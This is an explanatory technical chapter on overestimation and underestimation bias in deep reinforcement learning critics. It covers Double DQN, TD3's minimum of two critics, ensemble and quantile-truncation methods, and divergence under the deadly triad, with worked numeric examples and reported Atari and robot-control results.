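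### Double DQN

DQN's target network can serve as the second set of estimates. The standard DQN target uses this network both to choose the next action and to value it. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed this one step in 2016. In their Double DQN, the online network, meaning the one that DQN trains directly, chooses the action and the target network values it:

y = r + γQ⁻(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a))

Q is the online network and Q⁻ is the target network. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and it needs no additional network.

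Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it. The target network is a past version of the online network, so the two tend to overrate the same actions. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical and Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's. Training then changes the online network, while the target network stays fixed until the next copy. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies to reduce overestimation further.

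### Estimates and returns in 49 Atari games

To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues regularly paused training for evaluation runs of 125,000 steps and averaged the critic's highest output in each state the agent visited. After training, they ran the best policy the agent had learned and averaged the discounted returns from each state it visited. If the critic had no bias, its average estimate at the end of training would match the average return.

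DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In the plotted games, Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its own returns. Comparing the final critic's estimates with the best policy's returns probably understates the error in games where play got worse later in training, because the final policy's returns would have been lower.

In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, two extreme cases, DQN's estimates rose so far that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Another instability could have caused both, so the timing alone doesn't show that overestimation lowered the scores. The comparison with Double DQN is stronger evidence because only the target differed, and learning became much more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that the cause was overestimation, not the general instability of off-policy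 learning with function approximation. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate maximization bias, because changing the target also changes how errors feed back through bootstrapping, and the type of target affects how often estimates grow beyond any possible return.

On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the mean rose from 241.1% to 330.3%. The settings had been tuned for DQN, which put Double DQN at a disadvantage.

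In a harder test, each episode started from a position in a human expert's play, so an agent could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves. With the same settings, the median was 47.5% for DQN and 88.4% for Double DQN.

In the first test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Switching from DQN to Double DQN raised the score from 70% to 180% in Asterix but lowered it from 63% to 21% in Centipede. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

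### Training two deep Q-functions

Double DQN trains only one Q-function. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two, and each values the actions the other chooses, as in the original Double Q-learning algorithm. The two are separate outputs of one network and share all its hidden layers. Each has its own target network output and trains on a different batch of stored transitions.

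They tested the algorithm on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. They measured overestimation as the average estimate minus the average discounted return over all completed evaluation episodes, using the same clipped rewards as in training. During evaluation, the agent chose the action with the highest average of its two estimates, except for an average of one exploratory move in a thousand.

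Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no rewards. The partial separation in Double DQN (2016) therefore reduced the bias without removing it. Deep Double Q-learning also overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, and it scored higher in 47.

Nagarajan and colleagues then varied how much of the network the two Q-functions shared. They compared overall scores by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate:

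| Layers shared by the two Q-functions | Value error | Overall score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Usually the highest of the three | 31% higher |
| Only the early, image-processing layers | Intermediate, often negative | 32% higher |
| None | Usually the lowest, often negative | 23% higher |

Sharing fewer layers made the errors less correlated and lowered the estimates. The theory of the double estimator predicts this, including the underestimation. But the version with fully separate networks had the lowest score of the three.

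Separating the data had a similar effect. In tests on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues stored each transition in one of two buffers, so that it could train only one of the two Q-functions. This reduced overestimation substantially, but scores fell slightly when the Q-functions shared their hidden layers and a lot when they used separate networks. Networks that share neither data nor layers make more independent errors, but each has less data to learn from.

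Less training could also explain lower estimates, because overestimation builds up over many updates. Each Q-function in the new algorithm received half as many updates as the one in Double DQN. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the update rate on the same 11 games, the new algorithm still overestimated less than Double DQN, so the number of updates can't be the only cause. But the new algorithm scored worse at the higher rate, so they kept the lower one.

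### The bias and error that remain

Removing bias does not necessarily make the estimates more accurate. Weng and colleagues compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning late in training using mean-squared error, the average squared distance from the correct value, which counts variance as well as bias. They assumed that both algorithms converge, there is only one optimal policy, and step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/n. If Double Q-learning uses twice Q-learning's step size, the average of its two estimates has the same mean-squared error as Q-learning in the limit. Each estimate alone has an error at least as large as Q-learning's.

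The analysis assumes that the best action in each state is already known, so it applies only after maximization bias has disappeared. It doesn't rule out a large advantage for Double Q-learning earlier in training, such as the one in roulette.

Underestimation can also keep an agent from finding the best policy for a long time. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it receives 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, always staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Each round of training adds an independent random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate.

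If the critic already values the first state at 110, staying looks better by 10, and errors of this size cannot make moving look better. If the critic instead values the first state at 100.162, staying for one more step looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162, or about 100.26, while moving looks worth 100. With a gap this small, the errors make staying look better only 62.2% of the time. The average new value of the first state is 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100, which is again about 100.162. Training therefore doesn't change the estimate on average, even though it is almost 10 below the optimal value.

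A run of lucky errors can free the agent, but this may take a very long time. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of a similar version with normally distributed errors. Nearly a third of the runs had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations.

The estimate of 100.162 is, however, the exact value of a different policy, one that stays with a probability of 62.2% and moves otherwise. Ren and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the average update leaves the estimates unchanged, they equal the true values of the policy that the noisy choices produce. The proof requires the two sets of errors to be independent. "Unbiased" here therefore means correct on average for the policy that the noisy estimates select. An unbiased critic's estimates can still be far below Q* and vary widely.

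An ideal correction would remove the upward bias without adding a downward one. Van Hasselt considered estimating the overestimation and subtracting it, but noted that its size depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions. Zhu and Rigotti use the difference between successive estimates to adjust the choice of action, and a parameter sets the strength of the correction. They prove, for a simplified version of the estimator, that some setting removes the bias entirely, but in practice the agent cannot determine which one. In their grid experiments, a setting of 1 left some overestimation, 2 brought the estimate very close to the correct value, and 4 caused slight underestimation.

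Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, object that Double Q-learning gives users no control over how much it underestimates. Their method averages several sets of estimates and subtracts an adjustable penalty before taking the maximum. When the estimates are stored in a table, the penalty is the same for every action, so it lowers the target without changing which action has the highest estimate. The estimates converge to Q* if the penalty shrinks to zero during training. The user still has to choose the penalty without knowing how large the bias is. Many actor-critic agents instead use the minimum of two critics, which lowers the target by an amount that depends on how much the critics disagree.

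## Overestimation in actor-critic methods and the minimum of two critics

An actor-critic agent can overestimate even though its target contains no maximum. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a 2015 agent for continuous actions, uses the target

y = r + γQ⁻(s′, π⁻(s′))

Q⁻ is the target network, and π⁻ is a slowly updated copy of the actor. The actor is trained to choose actions that raise the critic's output, so π⁻(s′) tends to be an action with a high output, which may be partly due to a positive error. The actor's choice of action therefore brings maximization into the target, even though the formula looks like an ordinary evaluation of a fixed policy.

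Suppose an action is a single number a with a true value of −a², so the best action is 0. The critic outputs either −a² + 0.4a or −a² − 0.4a with equal probability, so its error at any fixed action averages zero. Its output peaks at a = 0.2 in the first case and at a = −0.2 in the second. At either peak the critic outputs 0.04, but the true value is −0.04, so an actor that reaches the peak always chooses an action that the critic overestimates by 0.08. Even an actor that starts at 0 and moves only 0.1 towards the peak reaches an action that the critic overestimates by 0.04.

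### The argument for a single actor update

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that, under certain conditions, one small actor update can cause overestimation. They compared two updates of equal length that start from the same policy π. One follows the gradient of the critic, the direction in which its output rises fastest, and leads to a policy π₁. The other follows the gradient of the true value Qπ, which a real agent doesn't know, and leads to π₂.

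If the steps are small enough, each update does better by its own standard. The critic's average output is at least as high for π₁'s actions as for π₂'s, while the average true value is at least as high for π₂'s actions as for π₁'s. The proof also assumes that the critic's average output for π₂'s actions is no lower than their true value. Together these give

critic's output for π₁ ≥ critic's output for π₂ ≥ true value for π₂ ≥ true value for π₁

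If the four numbers are 5.3, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.8, the critic overestimates the actions of the policy it produced by 0.5.

The middle inequality is an assumption, and a critic that is already far too low can violate it. When the steps differ in length, the proof needs the stricter condition that the critic is exactly right on average for a range of policies between π and π₂. The proof also defines the true value as the expected return from taking one new action and then following the old policy, π. The new policy's own return could be higher, so the proof doesn't directly compare the critic's estimate with the updated agent's return.

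The bias from one update may be tiny, but Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that it would build up over many updates, because an inflated estimate moves the actor towards a poor action, whose estimated value is then used in later targets. They tested this interaction between actor and critic in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged similarly whether the target network followed the critic slowly or copied it immediately. But if the policy kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged wildly with fast-updating target networks.

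### Double Q-learning with an actor

To measure the bias, Fujimoto and colleagues ran DDPG for a million steps in Hopper and in Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. DDPG clearly overestimated in both tasks. The paper plots the gap but gives no average figure.

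The correction from Double DQN barely helped in actor-critic agents. It uses the current actor to choose the next action and the target critic to value it, but the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. As a result, the overestimation was similar to DDPG's.

The original Double Q-learning worked better. This version has two actors and two critics, and it uses the other actor's critic to evaluate each actor's action. It reduced the overestimation without eliminating it. Both critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's outputs, so their errors are not independent. In some states the second critic's output for the first actor's action is higher than the first critic's, and the correction makes the target worse.

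Fujimoto and colleagues therefore capped the second critic's value at the first's by taking the smaller of the two, a method they called Clipped Double Q-learning. The resulting target is never higher than the first critic alone would give, and the method greatly reduced overestimation in Hopper and Walker2d.

### TD3 step by step

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) combines this minimum with two other changes to DDPG. It has one actor and two critics, each with a target network, and training repeats five steps:

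1. The agent takes the actor's action plus a little random noise and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. It draws 100 stored transitions. For each one, the target actor proposes an action at the next state, and the agent adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5.
3. Both target critics evaluate this noisy action ã, and the smaller value goes into the target, y = r + γ min(Q₁⁻(s′, ã), Q₂⁻(s′, ã)).
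4. Both critics take a training step towards the same y.
5. After every second critic update, the actor takes a step that raises the first critic's output, and the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the target critics output 50 and 47. TD3 trains both critics towards 1 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.53, whereas a target based on the first critic alone would be 50.5.

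Step 2 adds noise because a deterministic actor can settle on a narrow peak in the critic's output, and that peak may be only an error. Averaging over nearby actions flattens such peaks. As a result, the critics estimate the value of a slightly noisy policy, not of the actor's exact actions. The delay in step 5 lets the critics reduce their errors before the actor's next update.

The actor is trained to maximize only the first critic's estimate, so it still tends to choose actions that this critic overestimates. Taking the minimum of the two critics only limits how much of that error enters the targets.

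### The contribution of each part

Fujimoto and colleagues removed or replaced one part of TD3 at a time. The scores below are average returns at the end of ten training runs of a million steps:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
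| Without noise on the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum cut the score by 80% in Ant, a four-legged robot, and by nearly half in Hopper and Walker2d, but raised it slightly in HalfCheetah. The best agent in HalfCheetah used the Double DQN target, which had hardly reduced overestimation in the earlier measurements. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to a retuned DDPG, the score rose from 564 to 3,819 in Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 in HalfCheetah.

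The scores show how much taking the minimum affects performance, but they are only indirect evidence about value error. The comparisons with true returns covered only Hopper and Walker2d, so there is no measurement of the bias in Ant, where the minimum had a large effect, or in HalfCheetah, where it had no benefit.

### Underestimation from the minimum

The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the difference between them. If two critics have independent standard normal errors at a fixed action, half the difference averages 0.56, so the minimum is too low by 0.56 on average. The maximum is too high by the same amount. The shortfall grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors and shrinks as the critics' errors become more alike. Bootstrapping accumulates it as it does an upward bias. If every target on a long path had a shortfall of 0.56 and nothing offset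 it, the estimates would be about 56 too low at γ = 0.99.

In TD3 the action isn't fixed, because the actor favours actions that the first critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally good, the actor takes the one with the higher output from the first critic, and all errors are standard normal. The first critic is then 0.56 too high on average at the chosen action. The result of taking the minimum depends on how strongly the two critics' errors are correlated:

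| Correlation between the critics' errors | Average error of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 |
| 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.36 |
| 1 | +0.56 |

If the two critics are independent, the second one is right on average, so any bias in the minimum is downward. Taking the minimum changes nothing if the critics are identical. TD3's critics start from different random parameters but train on the same transitions towards the same targets, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. TD3's value estimates can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which bias is larger in that task at that stage of training.

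Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged that taking the minimum may cause underestimation, but they considered this far preferable to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread those errors. But avoiding an action also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct its estimate, so a good action with a low estimate can stay untried for a long time. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites three later papers that observed underestimation from the minimum in experiments.

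### More critics in the minimum

Changing the number of critics can adjust the bias. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) studied agents with a finite set of actions and N separate critics. Their method takes the lowest of the N critics' outputs for each action, then uses the highest of these minimums in the target. With N = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning.

They extended Thrun and Schwartz's calculation to N critics. With M equally good actions and the same kind of random errors, now between −τ and τ, the average bias in the target is

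γτ(1 − 2t), where t = [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [M/(M + 1/N)]

This formula gives the following biases, in multiples of γτ:

| Equally good actions | 1 critic | 2 critics | 3 critics | 4 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.42 |
| 3 | +0.50 | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.67 | +0.26 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| 10 | +0.82 | +0.46 | +0.19 | 0.00 |

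The bias rises with the number of actions and falls with the number of critics. With two critics, it is negative for two actions and positive for three. Three critics remove the bias almost exactly for five actions, but ten actions need four critics. The number of nearly equal actions varies between states, so no single number of critics removes the bias in every state. The table also uses the same τ throughout, although τ grows when more critics share a fixed set of samples.

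The order in which we take the minimum over critics and the maximum over actions also matters. Suppose one critic outputs 3 and 1 for two actions, and another outputs 1 and 3. Taking the minimum for each action and then the maximum of the results gives 1, while taking each critic's maximum and then the minimum of those gives 3. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, argue that taking the minimum first tends to underestimate values, while taking the maximum first tends to overestimate them.

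Lan and colleagues also questioned whether zero bias is the right goal. Overestimation draws the agent towards noisy regions, which helps if those regions are good. They modified Sutton and Barto's left-or-right example so that going left led to eight actions with noisy rewards. Q-learning found the best policy fastest when those rewards averaged slightly above zero, which made left the better choice, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the rewards averaged slightly below zero, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was fastest.

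### Random pairs from a larger ensemble

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2021) found that taking the minimum over more than three critics in Ant, a continuous task, made the bias strongly negative, and that this bias accumulated so quickly that learning became unstable. The paper's method, REDQ, takes the minimum over only some of its critics. It keeps ten critics, picks two at random for each update, and trains all ten towards a target that contains the smaller output of those two. The actor learns from the average of all ten.

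Chen and colleagues proved that if the critics' errors are independent, identically distributed and average zero, the expected bias depends only on how many critics enter the minimum. For example, the minimum of two critics picked at random from ten has the same distribution as the minimum of two critics in an ensemble of two. Taking the minimum over more critics lowers the bias until it is negative. Adding critics to the ensemble leaves the bias unchanged but makes the ensemble's average less noisy. Independence is again doubtful in practice, because all ten critics train towards the same target.

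REDQ was designed to reuse its data heavily, making 20 updates for each step in the environment where standard agents make one. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that frequent updates get more training out of few interactions but increase overestimation. Chen and colleagues built REDQ on SAC (soft actor-critic), an agent that takes the minimum of two critics and adds a reward bonus for unpredictable actions. They compared REDQ with SAC at 20 updates per step and with an ensemble that averages its critics' outputs instead of taking a minimum.

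They measured normalised bias as the critic's output minus the discounted return that followed, divided by the absolute value of the average return. If returns average 200 and the critic is 10 too low, the normalised bias is −0.05. They recorded its average over the state-action pairs that the policy visited, and its standard deviation, which shows how much the error varies between pairs.

In Ant, REDQ underestimated by a small and nearly constant amount for most of training, and the bias varied little between state-action pairs. SAC's average bias fluctuated at the higher update rate, and its bias varied a lot between pairs and between training runs. The averaging ensemble had a more uniform bias than SAC and learned faster, but REDQ learned fastest. Results in three other simulated robot tasks were similar. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of critics in the minimum, two gave the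 best overall performance. They also tried intermediate settings, such as 1.5, where half the updates used one critic and half used two.

### Dropping the highest predicted returns

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* that taking the minimum is coarse, because adding one critic can change the bias by a lot, and wasteful, because it ignores every output except the lowest.

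Their method, TQC (truncated quantile critics), uses critics that each output 25 quantiles of the possible returns, from poor outcomes to good ones. The average of these numbers is the estimated value. TQC pools the 125 numbers from five target critics, sorts them and drops the highest few, typically about 8%. Training then fits every critic to a target distribution made from the rest. If one critic's outputs are far higher than the others', most of the dropped numbers come from that critic. The actor learns to maximize the average of all 125 numbers, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and a second truncation would lower the estimates again.

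Dropping the highest predicted returns can remove real good outcomes as well as errors. Suppose the predicted returns are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, which average 10. Without the 30, the average is 5. This is an improvement if the 30 is an error, but if the action really earns 30 one time in five, the original estimate was correct and the new one is half what it should be.

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested TQC on a problem with one state, noisy rewards and known true values. They compared it with taking the minimum of several critics and with averaging them, varying the number of critics in each and the number of quantiles that TQC dropped. Over 100 runs, TQC could reach a smaller bias and a smaller variance across actions than either alternative. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot task, TQC scored 18,090, against 15,120 for TD3 and 12,410 for SAC. They chose the number of dropped quantiles separately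 for each task, and the number that maximises the score may not make the critic's output accurate. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that TQC is sensitive to this number and that the best value differs between environments.

More recent work also supports adjusting the bias to the task. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use two actors, which propose different next actions. One version of their target uses a weight between 0 and 1 to mix the minimum of two critics for one action with a single critic's output for the other. They report that overestimation helped in some environments and underestimation in others.

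### A single normalised critic

If overestimation comes partly from critics that fit noise, using networks less prone to fitting noise might make the minimum unnecessary. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, tested a version of this idea with STAC, an agent with only one critic. STAC uses layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a common scale, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

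STAC's critic outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation describes how much the target varies because of randomness in the next step and changes in the actor. Leaving out SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions, the target is

y = r + γ[μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′)]

where β sets the size of the penalty. Özalp derives an upper limit on the overestimation that would occur without this penalty. The limit grows with σ² and is higher when each actor update exploits the critic more fully, as happens with a higher actor learning rate. That fits TD3's reason for delaying the actor.

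Özalp reports that the penalty alone was enough to control overestimation, that dropout further improved stability and scores, and that the agent was competitive with existing methods while using less computation. So a second critic isn't essential. But STAC replaces the minimum with another downward correction, so its success doesn't show that a normalised critic would be accurate without one. A larger network doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the more flexible functions overestimated more in van Hasselt and colleagues' polynomial example.

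Other new agents also use the minimum. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a random multiple of the predicted standard deviation from each critic's output and then takes the smaller of two results.

### When pessimism reverses the order of two actions

Taking the minimum of the two critics lowers estimates more where the critics disagree more, so it can make the better of two actions look worse. This happens when the difference between the two reductions is larger than the difference between the uncorrected estimates.

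Gao and colleagues give an example in which a familiar action is worth 1 and an untried action is worth 2. The critic overestimates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. They conclude that the penalties reverse the order, but the corrected values are 1.00 and 1.60, so the untried action still looks better. Reversing the order would take a penalty of more than 1.1 on the untried action. If that penalty came from taking the minimum of two critics whose outputs average 2.1, the critics would have to differ by more than 2.2 on an action worth 2.

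The correction can still reverse the ranking of two actions when they are close in value and the agent has little experience of the better one. If the estimates are 10 and 10.2 before the correction, a penalty that is 0.3 larger for the second action reverses their order. The agent then keeps choosing the first action and gains no data about the second, so the critics may continue to disagree about it. Some agents instead add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration, but agents that learn from a fixed dataset often need the penalty because they cannot test uncertain actions.

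SAC trains its actor on the minimum of the two critics, so a reversal can directly affect which action the actor chooses. TD3 trains its actor on the first critic alone, so the effect is indirect, because an action that leads to states where the critics disagree gets a lower target.

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) samples several possible next actions and ranks them by the average of two critics minus a penalty for disagreement. To avoid relying on an unreliable ranking, it narrows the list only if the gap in scores is large compared with the disagreement. A third critic then checks the value of the selected action. Added to SAC, TD3 and the later agent TD7, the method achieved the highest average return in all twelve combinations of agent and task. It still uses the minimum of two critics as the reference value, which it then adjusts.

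Zou and colleagues note that disagreement between two critics cannot reveal an error that both share. If both critics output 15 for an action whose true value is 10, their disagreement is zero and their minimum is still 5 too high.

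## Divergence from bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data

The overestimation described so far comes from choosing between actions, either with a maximum or with an actor. But a critic's estimates can also grow far beyond any possible return when there is only one action and every reward is zero. This growth comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. DQN, TD3 and SAC use all three.

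### One weight shared by two states

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the mechanism with a two-state example from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The critic has a single adjustable weight, w, and outputs w for the first state and 2w for the second, so it is exactly right when w is 0.

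Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, and training updates only the first state. The critic outputs 1 for that state and 2 for the next, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the temporal-difference error is 0.8. The update raises w to 1.08, which moves the first state's value towards the target but also raises the second state's value from 2 to 2.16. The next target is therefore 1.944, and the error grows from 0.8 to 0.864.

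In general, each update changes w by

α(γ × 2w − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 0.5, w moves away from 0. With the numbers above, it grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates. The critic then outputs about 2,200 and 4,400 for two states whose true value is 0. If w had started at −1, the outputs would be about −2,200 and −4,400, so divergence can cause underestimation as easily as overestimation.

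The critic can represent the correct answer, w = 0, but training drives it away. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes w = 0 as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that a critic that starts exactly there stays there, but any deviation grows.

### How on-policy data correct the error

An update at the second state has the opposite effect. The critic outputs 2w, and the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the error is −0.2w. The output changes by 2 for every unit of w, which doubles the step, and w shrinks by 4%.

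An agent that follows these transitions visits the first state once and then stays in the second, so on-policy training updates the first state once and the second state at every later step. Starting from 1, w rises to 1.08 on the first update, then falls to about 0.14 over the next 50 and keeps shrinking towards 0.

Off-policy data can contain too few of these corrections. If training updates the two states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, so w still diverges. At this discount and step size, about two updates at the second state offset one at the first. At γ = 0.99, offsetting one takes more than 23, because each update at the second state then shrinks w by only 0.4%.

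Removing either of the other two features also stops the growth. Without bootstrapping, the target for the first state is the actual return of 0, and each update shrinks w by 10%. With a table instead of function approximation, the two states have separate values. The second stays at 2 because training never updates it, and the first settles at 1.8. These values are wrong but bounded.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* state that any two of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are safe together. This rule is reliable for linear critics, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. However, *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that a nonlinear critic, such as a neural network, can be unstable even with on-policy data.

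### Baird's counterexample

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, constructed a larger example with six states arranged as a star. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, five outer states lead to one inner state under the policy that the critic evaluates, but training samples all six states equally often. The linear critic's weights grow without bound because, as in the two-state example, training updates the outer states too often compared with the inner state that supplies their targets.

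The survey contrasts this failure with the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that also combined bootstrapping with function approximation. TD-Gammon learned on-policy, from games played by the policy it was evaluating. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of SARSA and of TD-Gammon's algorithm may oscillate but cannot diverge.

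The two-state example and Baird's both diverge without a maximum, since the critic evaluates a fixed policy, and without noise. According to the lecture slides, the instability can occur even in dynamic programming, where updates use exact expected values instead of samples. Double Q-learning therefore doesn't address the cause. The two-state example has only one action, so it makes no difference which estimate chooses it. Taking the minimum of two critics doesn't help if both weights start above 0, because the smaller weight still grows by 8% per update and the larger one follows it.

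### Soft divergence in Atari games

DQN combines all three features and still learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often divergence occurs in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They varied the target, the number of rewards in it, the network size, and how they sampled transitions from the replay buffer.

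With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute estimate at regular intervals. They called any estimate outside this range soft divergence, to distinguish it from growth to infinity.

No run diverged to infinity, meaning no estimate became too large for the computer to represent. But many estimates quickly grew to over a million, then typically fell back below 100 later in the run. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which is too short to reach the best possible scores but long enough to show this rise and fall.

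The two-state example can behave in the same way if the critic has one more adjustable number. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed its outputs to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and trained both w and u. The values first grew as if they would diverge, then returned to 0. If training updates both states equally often at γ = 0.9, u moves towards 3 and the outputs approach 4w and 5w. The second output is then only 1.25 times the first, instead of twice as large. At this ratio, the corrections at the second state outweigh the growth from the first, so w shrinks. A neural network has many more parameters that could have this effect, although nobody has shown that this happened in the Atari runs.

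The choice of target had a large effect on soft divergence. The study compared four targets, which differ in whether the online network or the target network chooses the next action and values it:

| Target | Chooses the action | Values the action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online network | Online network | 61% |
| Inverse Double Q-learning | Target network | Online network | 33% |
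| Target Q-learning | Target network | Target network | One of the two lowest rates |
| Double Q-learning | Online network | Target network | About 10% |

The first two targets both use the online network to value the action, so the drop from 61% to 33% suggests that maximization bias contributes to soft divergence. Because parameters are shared, overestimation in one maximum can spread to later targets. Using the target network instead of the online network to value the action lowered the rate further. Standard DQN uses target Q-learning and Double DQN uses the last target in the table, so the 61% figure describes a less stable algorithm than either. That figure also includes settings that van Hasselt and colleagues expected to cause instability.

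### Multi-step returns, network size and prioritised replay

An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it uses the critic's estimate, which it multiplies by γⁿ instead of γ, so bootstrapping has less influence. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and updates only at the first state, w stops growing once n reaches 7, because 2 × 0.9⁷ is less than 1. At γ = 0.99, n would have to be at least 69.

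The Atari agents became more stable with far fewer steps. With the Q-learning target, soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs with one-step returns and in 21% with ten-step returns. The other three targets showed the same trend. But the extra rewards in a longer return come from the older policy that generated the stored data, so the return is less closely tied to the policy the critic is supposed to evaluate.

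In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, Q-learning diverged more often with larger networks (67%) than with small ones (53%), while Double Q-learning diverged about 10% of the time at every size. They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a more flexible network can store the values of different states more independently, as a table does. Larger networks still achieved the best scores.

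Prioritised replay samples a transition more often if its temporal-difference error was large when it was last used in training. This can speed up learning, but it moves the training data further from the distribution the policy would produce. Switching from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for Double Q-learning. Importance sampling, which partly corrects for the uneven sampling by giving smaller updates to transitions drawn more often, reduced the instability somewhat.

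The structure of the stored data also affects the critic's estimates. In *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning*, Hoppe and Toussaint (2020) trained a small critic on every non-empty subset of four transitions in a navigation task with a reward of −1 per step, using ten random seeds for each subset. They again found soft divergence but no growth to infinity. Estimates were almost perfect for transitions that ended an episode, because the target is just the reward. Estimates varied the most between seeds when the stored transitions formed a loop from which no final state was reachable.

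The values in such a loop are well defined, and with γ = 0.9 each would be −10. But every target in the loop depends on other estimates rather than on a reward alone. Hoppe and Toussaint calculate exact values for part of the stored data and use them as lower bounds on the targets, which made soft divergence less common. These bounds are valid if each action has a fixed outcome.

### Unrealistic values and game scores

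Van Hasselt and colleagues found that settings with unrealistic estimates tended to have lower scores. One-step returns and strong prioritisation often led to both. This correlation doesn't prove that the large estimates caused the low scores, since a setting such as strong prioritisation could harm learning in other ways.

Some Q-learning runs were clear exceptions and still played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, ten times the highest possible value. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that in these cases the critic still ranked the actions roughly correctly. They also measured each run by its largest estimate, so a run could count as soft divergence even if most of its estimates were much lower.

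The best-performing combination in the study used the Q-learning target, the least stable of the four, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling. So an unstable target didn't prevent good play when the other settings limited its effect.

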